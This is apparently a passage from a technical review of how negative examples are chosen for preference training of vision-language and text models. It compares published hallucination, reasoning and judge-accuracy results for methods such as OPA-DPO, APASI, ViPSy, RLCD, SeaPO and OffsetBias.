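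These methods also differ in many other ways. HALVA compares individual phrases and has its own penalty for drifting from the reference model. RLAIF-V uses LLaVA-Next as its judge and repeats sampling and training over several rounds. OPA-DPO takes some of its chosen responses from RLAIF-V's dataset, so it benefits from that method. The number of training examples explains little of the difference in results, since OPA-DPO had the fewest in the table and HALVA the most.

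The ranking also depends on the test. HallusionBench consists of yes-or-no questions about charts, maps, optical illusions and other images. In Peng and colleagues' results, RLAIF-V lowered accuracy on this benchmark from 46.9 to 35.4 per cent, while POVID and HA-DPO left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 46.6 and 47.7 per cent. Training on the policy's own samples can therefore reduce invented objects while damaging another visual skill.

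### Conflicting scores for POVID

Published scores for the same method differ by more than many of the effects discussed here. The next table gives response-level rates on Object HalBench for LLaVA-1.5-7B from four papers. The APASI column comes from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and the ViPSy column comes from Nam and Jeong.

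| Method | OPA-DPO paper | APASI paper | SENTINEL paper | ViPSy paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 55.7% | 51.0% | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| POVID | 50.7% | 33.6% | 33.4% | 31.6% |
| HA-DPO | 54.0% | – | 37.0% | 39.0% |
| HALVA | 41.4% | – | – | 41.3% |
| RLAIF-V | 16.0% | 20.8% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| OPA-DPO | 13.0% | – | – | 8.6% |

POVID looks almost useless in the OPA-DPO paper and moderately effective in the other three. Yang, Luo and colleagues tested the released model on 300 images, always taking the most probable next token, and they warn that some studies use only 50 images. Smaller tests probably don't explain the difference, because the ViPSy paper gives POVID its lowest rate, and the response-level rates in that paper all correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 300.

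The cause is unclear. The untrained model's scores differ by less than 5 points, so the cause affected POVID and HA-DPO much more than the model they started from. A different version of the released weights, or a different way of loading them, could explain this. A harder set of images would probably raise every score.

The reported results differ in the same way on AMBER, where POVID's hallucination rate is 34.3 per cent in the OPA-DPO paper and 28.7 per cent in both the SENTINEL and ViPSy papers. If the lower figure is right, injected errors reduced hallucinations by about a fifth, and the claim that a model is unlikely to benefit from them is too strong.

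The ranking of the methods varies less across papers than their scores do. In all three papers that test both POVID and HA-DPO, POVID does somewhat better than HA-DPO, and RLAIF-V does far better than either. Comparisons between sources of negatives are more reliable within one paper, preferably in an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

### Off-policy chosen responses

Yang, Luo and colleagues attribute the weakness of correction methods to the chosen responses. The objective behind DPO penalises a policy for diverging from the reference model. If the reference model gives a corrected description zero probability, any policy that gives it a positive probability receives an infinite penalty, so they conclude that DPO can never learn such a response.

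Taken literally, this applies only to responses with a probability of exactly zero, which language models almost never assign. Raising one description's probability from e⁻²⁰⁰ to 1 per cent adds only about 2 to the divergence. With a β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, which a good response could easily justify.

Their argument from the gradient is more convincing. Suppose a corrected description has 100 tokens, and the policy gives each a probability of 5 per cent. If training doubles each probability while the rejected response's probability stays the same, the gap in implicit reward reaches 0.1 × 100 × log 2, or about 6.9. The pair's weight is then about 0.001, so the pair contributes almost nothing further to training. But each token of the correction still has a probability of only 10 per cent, and the model will hardly ever produce the whole description.

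OPA-DPO tries to avoid this by making the corrections more probable first:

1. The policy describes each image.
2. GPT-4V scores every sentence and revises the faulty ones, changing as little as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the revised descriptions and on reference answers makes both more probable. This is the "on-policy alignment" in the method's name.
4. Preference training starts from the fine-tuned model, with the original descriptions as the rejected responses.

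Yang, Luo and colleagues checked 200 heavily revised descriptions. Ordinary DPO barely changed the average log-probability of the tokens in these descriptions, whereas the full procedure raised it substantially. This increase is unsurprising because step 3 trains the model to reproduce such text, so the hallucination rates on AMBER are a better test.

| Training | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
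| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Supervised alignment only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Both | 11.6% | 12.8% |

The last two rows use the same preference pairs, so the source of the negatives cannot explain the difference between the two rows. Adding the alignment step roughly halves the rate for both models. Preparing the policy for the chosen responses can evidently matter as much as many changes to the rejected responses.

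The table gives weaker support to the claim that alignment makes DPO itself work better. For the smaller model, alignment alone lowers the rate by 11.5 percentage points and preference training alone by 12.1. Together they lower it by 23.1 points, slightly less than the sum, as one might expect if the two work independently. For the larger model, the separate reductions are 10.4 and 4.3 points and the combined one is 19.0, more than the sum, so alignment does seem to help DPO in that case.

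The difference between the 22.6 per cent from preference training alone and POVID's 34.3 may not be due only to the policy's own errors, because OPA-DPO's loss has two other terms. One compares the same text paired with clear and with partly masked images, and the other keeps the chosen responses from losing probability. Without these terms, the full method's rate on the smaller model rises from 11.6 to 16.2 per cent, and the share of descriptions that get stuck repeating themselves rises from 0.6 to 15.1 per cent.

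Some of the improvement also comes from more cautious descriptions. Coverage falls from 51.6 to 47.9 per cent with the full method, and Yang, Luo and colleagues say that the model avoids uncertain claims and omits some ambiguous details. In one of their examples, it correctly describes three people in a field but no longer mentions the trees around them.

### More and less realistic injected errors

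Lu and colleagues hold the training method constant and vary how closely the deliberate errors resemble naturally occurring ones. Their method, APASI, uses no judge or other language model. The chosen response is the policy's own description of an image, and the rejected response is a copy in which the policy has replaced one or more sentences with invented ones.

The work began with a study of how LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates. About 68 per cent of the absent objects it mentioned were among the five objects that most often appear alongside something that really was in the picture. Hallucinations also tended to come late in the description. Deleting the fifth sentence lowered the response-level hallucination rate from 51.0 to 37.0 per cent, while deleting the first lowered it only to 49.8 per cent.

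APASI tries to reproduce these habits:

1. A program counts which objects appear together in the policy's descriptions of about 23,000 images.
2. It picks a sentence to replace, never the first, and favours later ones.
3. It picks an object that often accompanies those in the remaining sentences but that the description does not mention.
4. The policy receives the start of a new sentence, such as "There is a table", and completes it without seeing the image.

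In one example, a man stands in a courtyard with a kite, and the policy invents a sentence about a nearby table that may be for holding the kite. Because the policy writes this sentence from the text alone, it resembles what the policy produces when relying on expectation rather than the picture.

The table gives the results on Object HalBench for APASI and for four changes to its injected errors.

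| Rejected response | Responses with a hallucination | Object mentions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.0% | 13.7% |
| Likely object, described by the policy | 38.1% | 9.2% |
| The same, without favouring later sentences | 39.7% | 9.7% |
| Random object, described by the policy | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| Likely object, swapped in as a single word | 49.6% | 13.5% |
| New sentence with no assigned object | 66.7% | 21.0% |

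The comparison between likely and random objects is the cleanest because the policy writes the false sentence the same way in both. Choosing a likely object roughly doubles the fall in the response-level rate, from 6.6 to 12.9 points. With 300 test images, as in the OPA-DPO study, each rate would have a standard error of almost 3 points, so this difference alone could be partly due to chance. However, likely objects also give better results on the share of wrong mentions and on AMBER's CHAIR score, which is 6.0 per cent with likely objects and 7.0 per cent with random ones.

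Swapping a single word to create negatives gave almost no improvement. The swaps produced absurd descriptions, such as a man holding a car with long streamers, which the policy would probably never write. These edits were also much smaller than a new sentence, so either their absurdity or their size could explain the result. The random objects were also off-policy in content, but they still helped.

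Leaving out the assigned object made the model worse than it was without preference training. Without a required object, there was often nothing to make the policy generate a false sentence. In the kite example, it wrote that the kite was flying high in the sky, which was true. Training then penalised a correct sentence and favoured the original description, which may have included a hallucination.

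Even the full version of APASI does not guarantee that the invented sentence is false, because step 3 checks that an object is missing from the description, not from the image. Realistic errors worked better than random ones even though their labels should be noisier, since a likely object is presumably in the image more often than a random one.

Lu and colleagues also used the dataset's reference descriptions as the chosen responses and injected the errors into them. The response-level rate was again 38.1 per cent. This doesn't contradict the argument about off-policy chosen responses, because LLaVA-1.5 had already been trained on those descriptions in supervised fine-tuning.

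### How much of the response to corrupt

Lu and colleagues come closer than most to measuring whether staged errors are on-policy. They varied the share of sentences replaced and plotted the probability of the chosen and rejected descriptions under the policy for 1,000 examples. Replacing fewer sentences made the rejected descriptions more probable and harder to distinguish from the chosen ones.

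That is partly automatic, because a description with one invented sentence out of five is still mostly the policy's own text. The histograms are weaker evidence about whether the invented sentence is itself an error the policy is likely to make. They do show that a developer can adjust how far off-policy a rejected response is without changing how the errors are made. Developers can also adjust the severity of the errors, as SeaPO does in text models.

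Replacing 20 or 30 per cent of the sentences gave the best response-level rate, 38.1 per cent in both cases. The rate was 46.4 per cent when 60 per cent of the sentences were replaced and 49.2 per cent when 10 per cent were. Lu and colleagues attribute the 10 per cent result to descriptions that were too short to have even one sentence replaced, which made about half the pairs unusable. But the loss of data may not fully explain the result, since training on a random 6,000 of the 23,000 ordinary pairs still gave a rate of 46.0 per cent.

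They then built a three-round curriculum from this, to move from obvious contrasts to subtle ones. In successive rounds, the policy wrote new descriptions, injected errors into 60, then 40, then 20 per cent of the sentences, and trained on the new pairs. The response-level rate was 31.7 per cent after three rounds, compared with 38.1 per cent after a single round at 20 per cent.

To test the order, they compared the curriculum with its reverse and with constant shares of 20 and 60 per cent. The falling share gave the steadiest progress and the best final score, but they made this comparison on MM-Vet, which measures general ability rather than hallucination specifically. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop in hallucinations came from the curriculum and how much from three rounds of training on fresh data.

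APASI improved more with more data. With about 130,000 pairs and a single round, its rate fell to 23.2 per cent, close to the 20.8 per cent that Lu and colleagues report for RLAIF-V. The two were also close on AMBER's CHAIR score, at 3.5 and 2.8 per cent. Injected errors can therefore work nearly as well as self-sampling if they resemble the errors the model tends to make and there are enough of them, though RLAIF-V probably needed fewer pairs.

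APASI's ablation has no condition that trains on the policy's natural errors, so it compares staged errors only with each other. It also doesn't test ordinary instructions to make a mistake. Lu and colleagues argue that "bad prompts" fail to imitate real hallucinations, and cite STIC, which gets its rejected responses from misleading questions and corrupted images. They report STIC's results on only three tests, all of general ability. APASI's single-round version does better than STIC on two and worse on the third, which is little evidence about hallucinations either way.

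### Samples from the policy and from stronger models

The best recent results come from methods that sample both responses from the policy. One is Nam and Jeong's ViPSy. The policy writes eight captions of an image, and a text-to-image model generates a new image from each caption. A larger vision-language model compares each new image with the original and lists the objects they share. Objects that recur across these lists are probably in the original image.

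The policy then writes eight more descriptions with this list in its prompt. The larger model picks the description best supported by the image as the chosen response and the least supported as the rejected one. DPO uses the ordinary prompt without the list, just as a developer using instructed errors may remove the instruction before training. Unlike that instruction, the list is meant to make the descriptions more accurate, so the policy made the remaining errors despite it.

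With 7,000 pairs, ViPSy lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER hallucination rate from 36.8 to 9.6 per cent. In the same comparison, SENTINEL reached 13.6 per cent and OPA-DPO 13.7. On Object HalBench, the response-level rates were 4.0 per cent for ViPSy, 5.3 for SENTINEL and 8.6 for OPA-DPO. In all three methods, the negatives are text that the policy itself generated.

Nam and Jeong also had other models write the eight descriptions, keeping the images and the lists of objects the same.

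| Model that wrote both responses | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.3% | 36.8% |
| The policy | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.6% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.6% | 24.3% |

The other models are considerably more capable than LLaVA-1.5-7B, yet training on their descriptions improved it much less. This supports training on the policy's own samples, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected responses, because the chosen ones changed too. A strong model's worst description may also contain few hallucinations, so the pair would contrast two mostly correct texts. Keeping the policy's chosen descriptions and replacing only the rejected ones would have distinguished between these explanations.

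The list of objects had a smaller effect. Nam and Jeong average five hallucination scores from the two benchmarks, and the untrained model's average is 25.2. Training on ordinary samples from the policy, without the list, lowers the average to 7.1, and adding the list lowers it to 3.7, so most of the improvement comes from plain sampling and a capable judge.

The choice of judge made little difference. Two alternative judges agreed with the usual one on 98.4 and 95.8 per cent of selections. All three could overlook the same errors, but the selections evidently do not depend on the quirks of a single model.

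These large effects may be particular to LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that invents objects in about half of its Object HalBench descriptions. ViPSy cuts its average hallucination score by 85 per cent, but cuts the scores of four newer models by 12 to 25 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, goes from 9.0 to 7.6 per cent on Object HalBench and from 26.4 to 23.3 per cent on AMBER. Newer models have fewer such errors to remove, and Nam and Jeong's results include no similar comparison of sources for them. The advantage of the policy's own samples could be smaller for these models, or larger if the remaining errors are more specific to each model.

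### Errors about time

A caption can name every object correctly and still misreport what happened, for example by wrongly saying that the car started before the door closed. A test that counts invented objects would miss this error, and so would SENTINEL's two detectors. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not handle video errors that require long-term reasoning.

*CounterVid*'s permuted captions avoid one weakness of APASI's word swaps, which can produce text as odd as a man holding a car. Each clip's caption keeps its natural wording, and only the order is false. But like APASI's random choice of objects, a random permutation doesn't depend on which events the policy tends to confuse. A captioner might often reverse a bark and a slamming door, yet almost never say that someone drove away before getting into the car.

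A developer could adapt APASI's approach to this problem by giving the captioner the dog, the door and the car as a list, without the video, and having it predict their order. A wrong prediction would make a plausible rejected caption, because it would reflect what the model has learned about how such scenes unfold. The known order of *CounterVid*'s clips would also guarantee that the caption was false, which APASI's check on objects does not.

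The damaged videos in *Temporal Preference Optimization* and *TEMPLE* probably lead to more omissions than errors in the order of events, so those pairs may teach the model less about order. Damaging the videos only slightly might produce more captions that confuse events, but it would also produce more that are still correct.

The training data in *When Vision Speaks for Sound* include the fine-tuned model's own wrong outputs as well as altered annotations. The model's own outputs are useful for audio and video together because they can contain mistakes that a script that only shifts timestamps would never produce. For example, a model that has learned to associate closing doors with bangs may report a bang in a silent clip of a door closing. A score from training on the mixture does not show how much each part contributed, so the image experiments remain the more informative evidence on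 the source of negatives.

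## Experiments with instructed and injected errors in text

The text experiments support using deliberate errors as negatives more strongly than the image experiments do, partly because some of the text experiments use models that are better at writing a bad answer than at recognising one.

### Labels from a pair of prompts

Yang and colleagues designed RLCD (Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation) for a base model without preference training. Its two prompts contain the same dialogue, with a short phrase in parentheses just before the assistant's turn. The phrase is a request for a harmless response in one prompt and a harmful response in the other. Each response's label comes from its prompt, so no judge compares the responses.

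In one dialogue, a user wants to ruin someone's reputation. When LLaMA-7B answered the ordinary prompt twice, both answers helped the user, but an AI judge gave one of them a 58 per cent chance of being better. With the contrasting phrases in the prompts, the chosen answer called the plan a bad idea, while the rejected one told the user to go ahead.

Yang and colleagues' rule that the two prompts should look alike applies to format as well as wording. When the task is to outline a story, both prompts end in "1." so that both answers begin as numbered lists. If only the good prompt did so, the preference model might learn to reward numbering. For harmlessness, Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of phrases and picked one at random each time, which probably kept any single phrase from influencing all the rejected answers.

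For RLCD, Yang and colleagues collected pairs for about 40,000 prompts per task and used them to train a preference model, which then guided reinforcement learning on LLaMA-7B. DPO would directly lower the policy's probability of producing the rejected answers, but RLCD uses those answers only to train the preference model. Its reinforcement learning works on answers the policy writes, so RLCD avoids much of the risk that unlikely negatives carry in DPO. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for using the same pairs with DPO, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

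The main comparison is with pairs sampled from one ordinary prompt and labelled by an AI judge. People rated 200 pairs of final outputs per test. In the table, each pair of human scores adds up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 preferred RLCD's output in 1,000 comparisons.

| Test | People, 7B generator | People, 30B generator | GPT-4, 7B | GPT-4, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
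| Harmlessness | 5.62 to 3.38 | 4.71 to 4.29 | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | 4.64 to 4.36 | 4.50 to 4.50 | 71.0% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 to 3.12 | 4.51 to 4.49 | 85.4% | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 to 3.03 | 4.76 to 4.24 | 78.5% | 35.9% |

RLCD has a clear lead when a 7-billion-parameter model generates and labels the data, but only a very small one when a 30-billion-parameter model does. The model being trained is LLaMA-7B in both cases, so the difference comes from the data.

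A further experiment suggests that most of RLCD's lead came from the labels. Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's pairs but had the AI judge relabel them. With the 7B generator, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86.0 per cent of harmlessness comparisons, 86.3 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 88.8 per cent of outline comparisons. With the 30B generator, the figures were 54.6, 47.3 and 36.4 per cent. These are mostly close to RLCD's results against ordinary samples labelled by the same kind of judge, so once the judge supplied the labels, it apparently mattered little whether the answers came from contrasting prompts or from one ordinary prompt.

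The 7B judge was also very poor. The preference model trained on the judge's labels agreed with human labels on 35.6 per cent of 2,000 harmlessness pairs, which is worse than guessing, compared with 52.4 per cent for RLCD's preference model. For helpfulness, the figures were 60.6 and 64.4 per cent. As the theory of label noise predicts, RLCD is therefore good evidence for staged errors when no competent judge is available, but it is weaker evidence when one is.

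Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chosen answers alone. With 7B data, people rated RLCD much higher than this baseline on helpfulness (5.73 to 3.27) but about the same on harmlessness (4.51 to 4.49). GPT-4, however, rated RLCD more harmless in 69.7 per cent of comparisons. RLCD adds both rejected answers and reinforcement learning to the baseline, so neither result isolates the effect of the negatives.

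### Errors edited into good answers

*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of injected errors in text. It uses the prompts and preferred answers from UltraFeedback. The model to be trained receives a question, the preferred answer, and the name and description of an error type, then rewrites the answer to include an error of that type. The types are correctness (a wrong fact or calculation), logic (faulty reasoning) and hallucination (invented information).

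Some of the results are plausible mistakes, such as an answer that called exams one of many ways to measure knowledge and now calls them the only way. Others are absurd. An answer about atoms in Descartes' time now describes "tiny invisible fairies" and a "fairy theory", which a model trying to answer the question would hardly ever write.

For comparison, Rao and colleagues also trained on the same dataset's original negatives. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO raised the average score from 64.3 to 64.8 with the original negatives and to 69.4 with the edited ones. With KTO, the averages were 65.7 and 70.2. The edited negatives' advantage was about 4.5 points with both methods, so it doesn't seem to depend on the choice of loss.

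That average covers seven scores, two of which come from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model favours true answers over common falsehoods. The next table separates TruthfulQA from the other five tests, which cover mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge. All the training in the table uses KTO.

| Model | Other tests: untrained | Original negatives | Edited negatives | TruthfulQA: untrained | Original negatives | Edited negatives |
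|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 62.6 | 62.8 | 61.0 | 44.0 | 47.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.4 | 51.5 | 53.6 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.7 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 50.9 | 58.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.6 | 75.8 | 78.3 | 60.4 | 60.8 | 60.8 |

On the other tests, all three Qwen models scored 2 to 3 points higher with the edited negatives than with the original ones. Llama3-8B did worse on several of these tests than it had before preference training, falling from 28.0 to 25.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 68.5 to 62.9 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its higher overall average comes entirely from TruthfulQA and a 4-point gain in coding.

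This kind of training can also easily raise a model's TruthfulQA results. One of the test's two scores is the share of probability that the model gives to the true answers among a fixed set of candidates. Preference training on a true answer and a falsified copy similarly raises the probability of the true answer relative to the false one. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model states fewer falsehoods when it writes its own answers.

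Injected hallucinations also made outputs noticeably shorter after training. Rao and colleagues warn that short answers can hurt performance on problems that need many steps, but their experiments don't show whether this caused Llama3-8B's losses. On Qwen2.5-7B, hallucinations alone raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 72.5 to 74.4, so shorter outputs don't always hurt performance.

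#### What the baseline leaves out

UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, written by various models. A GPT-4 scoring model picks the best as the chosen response, and the original negative is drawn at random from the other three. The study therefore compares injected errors with other models' natural answers, some of which may have no errors. It does not directly test the effect of using the policy's own errors as negatives.

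An edited negative also shares most of its wording with the chosen answer, while an original negative may differ from it in length, style and content. Some of the 4.5 points could come from this close match, which cancels out surface features, and some from better labels. Rao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to check for each error type before and after editing. It found logic errors in 11,249 of the original answers and 45,815 of the edited ones. If the count covers all 64,000 or so prompts, the model did not find the requested error in more than a quarter of the edited answers.

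The source of the edits mattered less than an on-policy argument would suggest. After training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.2 when it had edited the answers itself, 71.0 when a 72-billion-parameter model had edited them, and 66.4 when a 1.5-billion-parameter model had. A stronger model evidently injects errors more reliably. However, the original answers came from other models, so even the answers Qwen edited were mostly text it had not written.

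#### Matching errors to tasks

The results of Rao and colleagues only partly support their claim that training against a type of error improves the tasks in which it is common. A mixture of all three types averaged 70.2 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 68.5 for errors of no specified type. But correctness errors alone averaged 68.3 and lowered the GSM8K score from 72.5 to 69.6, even though that test should reveal calculation mistakes. Combining correctness and logic errors raised the GSM8K score to 79.8. Using varied errors seems to have helped more than matching one error type to one task.

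### How bad the rejected answer should be

Rao and colleagues also varied the severity of the errors without specifying a type. A separate model, told to ignore factual mistakes, rated how well the edited answers were written. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The TruthfulQA column shows how often the model picks the true answer.

| Severity | Average score | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Writing quality of negatives |
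|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 64.3 | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 | – |
| Minor | 66.4 | 57.3 | 64.4 | 49.8 | 7.30 |
| Moderate | 67.4 | 56.7 | 67.6 | 52.3 | 7.05 |
| Major | 68.5 | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 6.51 |
| Critical | 64.4 | 53.3 | 62.1 | 45.7 | 3.46 |

Major errors gave the best average, while critical errors, which make an answer almost entirely wrong, gave practically no improvement. The negatives with critical errors were also badly written, scoring 3.46 compared with 6.87 for the dataset's original negatives, so the policy could probably distinguish them from good answers by style alone. Minor edits may leave some answers good enough that training against them does harm.

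The best severity depends on the task, though. Minor errors did slightly better than major ones on MATH, and errors of every severity lowered the GSM8K score. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a sharper contrast using a different training method, which can add one stored wrong solution per problem. Adding solutions with a largely valid derivation and one local error raised average accuracy over 32 attempts by 2.02 points, while adding clearly invalid solutions lowered it by 0.52 points. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 3.92 points with near-correct solutions and fell by 4.03 points with invalid ones.

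### Convincing errors and sampled errors

If near-correct solutions make good negatives, a developer could train a model to produce them. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains such a generator, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reversing the usual reward for mathematics. The reward is highest for a well-formatted solution with a wrong final answer, and it increases further if a reward model rates the solution highly and a judge finds its reasoning coherent. A correct answer receives only a small bonus for coherence, and a solution with broken formatting loses a point. Without that penalty, the generator could fail simply by making its answer unreadable.

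In one example, the reward model scored the generator's wrong solution 3.34 and a correct one 3.21. A wrong solution from ordinary sampling scored −3.13.

Di and colleagues then ran DPO on models already trained with reinforcement learning, always using the target model's own correct solutions as the chosen responses. Using the generator's errors as negatives raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven benchmarks by about 2 points. Only the generator's errors improved on reinforcement learning for all three models tested. Errors from rejection sampling, which keeps ordinary samples with wrong final answers, did not consistently improve on it.

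This is the strongest result here in favour of deliberate errors, because the experiment compares them with sampled mistakes and checks final answers, which makes the labels on both sides fairly reliable. The improvement extended even to Llama3.1-8B, although the generator's text came from another model family. But the deliberate errors differed from the sampled ones in plausibility as well as intention. Di and colleagues did not report a condition that kept only the sampled errors with high reward-model scores, so choosing natural errors more carefully might give the same benefit. The two sets of pairs may also cover different problems, because the generator can supply wrong answers to problems that the target model nearly always solves.

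Developers can also use both kinds of error together. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, found that about three quarters of Qwen2-7B's mathematical errors were slips within a step, such as a miscalculation or a dropped term. They had the same model make such slips in its own correct solutions, changing only about ten tokens per step. They then trained the model on pairs of original and edited solutions, along with ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect samples. Its score rose from 85.4 to 88.4 per cent on GSM8K and from 52.2 to 59.9 per cent on MATH.

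The edited steps avoid two weaknesses of instructed errors, because the error types come from the model's real mistakes and the surrounding text is the model's own. But the edited steps are also nearly identical to the chosen steps, and Razin and colleagues expect likelihood displacement when the two are this similar. Xu and colleagues therefore add a term that takes effect whenever a correct response becomes less probable than under the reference model. The main scores come from training on the whole mixture, so they don't show how much the edited steps contributed.

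Two narrower comparisons show how much the result depends on what synthetic errors are compared with. *OS-Oracle* (2025) trains critics that judge actions on computer interfaces, such as clicking a button. With 50,000 negatives of each kind, synthetic wrong actions produced a clearly better critic than actions GPT-4o had labelled wrong, which left the critic worse than the baseline. The paper attributes this to noisy labels, so the result, like RLCD's, reflects unreliable judging more than the realism of the errors.

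*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a contrary result for DPO. The task is to write a book review as a particular customer would. On ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the customer's real review, DPO scored 0.360 with other customers' real reviews as negatives and 0.332 with reviews written by a language model. Two other training methods scored higher on ROUGE-1 with the model-written reviews than with the real ones. Another customer's review is not an error in the usual sense, but it shares the general style of real reviews, so the main thing left to learn is the target customer's personal taste.

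### Training judges on staged errors

Deliberate errors carry less risk in training a judge, which only has to recognise them, than in DPO. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) train a judge without human labels. A language model answers a question, writes a related but different question, and answers that one well. The second answer becomes the rejected response to the original question. It can be fluent and entirely true, since its only fault is that it answers a different question.

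Wang, Kulikov and colleagues use these pairs to train a judge, treating the intended winner of each pair as the correct answer. The judge compares the two answers up to 15 times, giving its reasoning each time, and they keep one judgement that picks the intended winner. They then fine-tune Llama-3-70B-Instruct on these judgements and repeat the process with the improved judge. After five rounds, its score on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, had risen from 75.4 to 88.3. The same procedure with human preference labels peaked at 87.0.

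They also tried directly asking for a bad answer to the original question. A judge trained on these answers scored 80.7, well above the untrained judge but below the 83.8 for answers to altered questions. A good-faith answer to an altered question probably has fewer signs of deliberate failure for the judge to pick up.

They also tested sampled errors, using correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems. A judge trained on these scored 79.3 overall, compared with 83.5 for a judge trained on altered questions. It scored higher on reasoning (83.0 to 81.6), and its deficit was concentrated in the hard chat category (58.8 to 70.6). Much of that category comes from LLMBar, a test whose misleading answers include some written for altered questions. The two judges' training questions also differed, so the overall gap is weak evidence about whether sampled errors are worse in general.

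*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) uses both instructed errors and answers to altered questions to train a judge to ignore style. Judges tend to prefer long, specific answers like those of GPT-4, which wrote many of the preferred answers in common training sets. Park and colleagues instead have GPT-4 write most of the rejected answers and take the chosen ones from weaker models or existing datasets, so a judge can no longer succeed by rewarding GPT-4's style.

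The instructed errors used by Park and colleagues include wrong facts, missing parts and irrelevant additions. GPT-4 checks that each answer is really wrong. Another filter removes any pair that both GPT-3.5 and an earlier judge model judge correctly. This filter and the removal of poor generations discard about 60 per cent of the material. The remaining 8,504 pairs are added to 268,000 ordinary preference examples.

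For a judge based on Llama-3-8B, the extra pairs raised agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 73.7 to 77.9 per cent. The MT-Bench answers are ordinary outputs from six models, so what the judge learned from staged errors transferred to natural ones. The next table shows accuracy after removing each kind of staged pair. Its MT-Bench column also includes GPT-4's preferences.

| Staged pairs in training | LLMBar | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
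|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |
| Without answers to altered questions | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Without instructed errors | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

Answers to altered questions mattered a lot on LLMBar and hardly at all elsewhere, while instructed errors contributed 3 to 5 points on every test. The better kind of negative therefore seems to depend partly on whether the test contains similar traps, which qualifies the result from *Self-Taught Evaluators*. Park and colleagues did not include a condition with the same number of sampled errors, so their gains could partly come from the 8,504 extra pairs chosen for difficulty.

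Training on the pairs also reduced accuracy on some tests. When Park and colleagues used them to update an existing reward model, its accuracy rose from 65.1 to 80.7 per cent on hard chat questions but fell from 99.4 to 97.2 per cent on easy ones. It also fell from 91.7 to 58.3 per cent on examples designed to mislead a judge with familiar facts, though that test has only 12 examples, each shown with the answers in both orders. Park and colleagues warn that counter-examples to one bias can introduce the opposite bias, and recommend their dataset only as a supplement. They also doubt that models in everyday use often produce answers as deceptive as some of those in their test set.

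### When the rejected answer suits another prompt

An instructed response is often a good answer to the instruction that produced it. If someone asks for a story in which fairies hold the world together, the "fairy theory" is not a mistake. Because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, training against a text under one prompt can also make it less likely under others, including those where it is a good answer.

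Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, measured this effect and tried to correct it. They work with natural near misses from the policy, such as an answer in three bullet points when the prompt asked for two:

1. The policy answers a prompt that has several checkable requirements, and some answers meet only part of them.
2. A stronger model gives a hint, and the policy writes a corrected answer that meets every requirement. The usual pair prefers this correction to the failed answer.
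3. The stronger model writes a new prompt that the failed answer does satisfy, for example by asking for three bullet points.
4. A reverse pair prefers the failed answer to the correction under this new prompt.

Wang, Lu and colleagues then trained the policy with ordinary DPO on 1,443 usual pairs and 282 reverse pairs. They compared its implicit rewards for the failed answer and the correction on 146 held-out examples. After training on the usual pairs alone, the failed answer had the higher reward under the prompt it suited in 6.8 per cent of cases. Adding the reverse pairs raised this to 62.3 per cent, and the correction still had the higher reward under the original prompt in every case.

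Implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so the 6.8 per cent means that training had nearly always moved the policy in the wrong direction on requests for three bullet points. It doesn't mean that the policy had stopped giving three bullet points when asked. The reverse pairs mostly cancelled that movement, raising the average margin in favour of the failed answer from −0.349 to 0.011.

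The content of the new prompts mattered. Repeating 282 of the usual pairs left the figure at 6.8 per cent, while reverse pairs with prompts made by mechanically changing the violated requirement raised it to 32.9 per cent. In a separate blind check of 200 examples, people agreed with the reverse preference 99 per cent of the time.

The effect also appeared in the policy's answers. Multi-IF tests instruction following in three-turn conversations in eight languages. On the third turn, Qwen3-4B scored 69.5 before training, 66.1 after training on the usual pairs, and 70.5 after training on the full set, which adds the reverse pairs. On another instruction-following test, training on the usual pairs increased the average output from 1,584 to 5,920 tokens, while training on the full set increased it only to 2,565.

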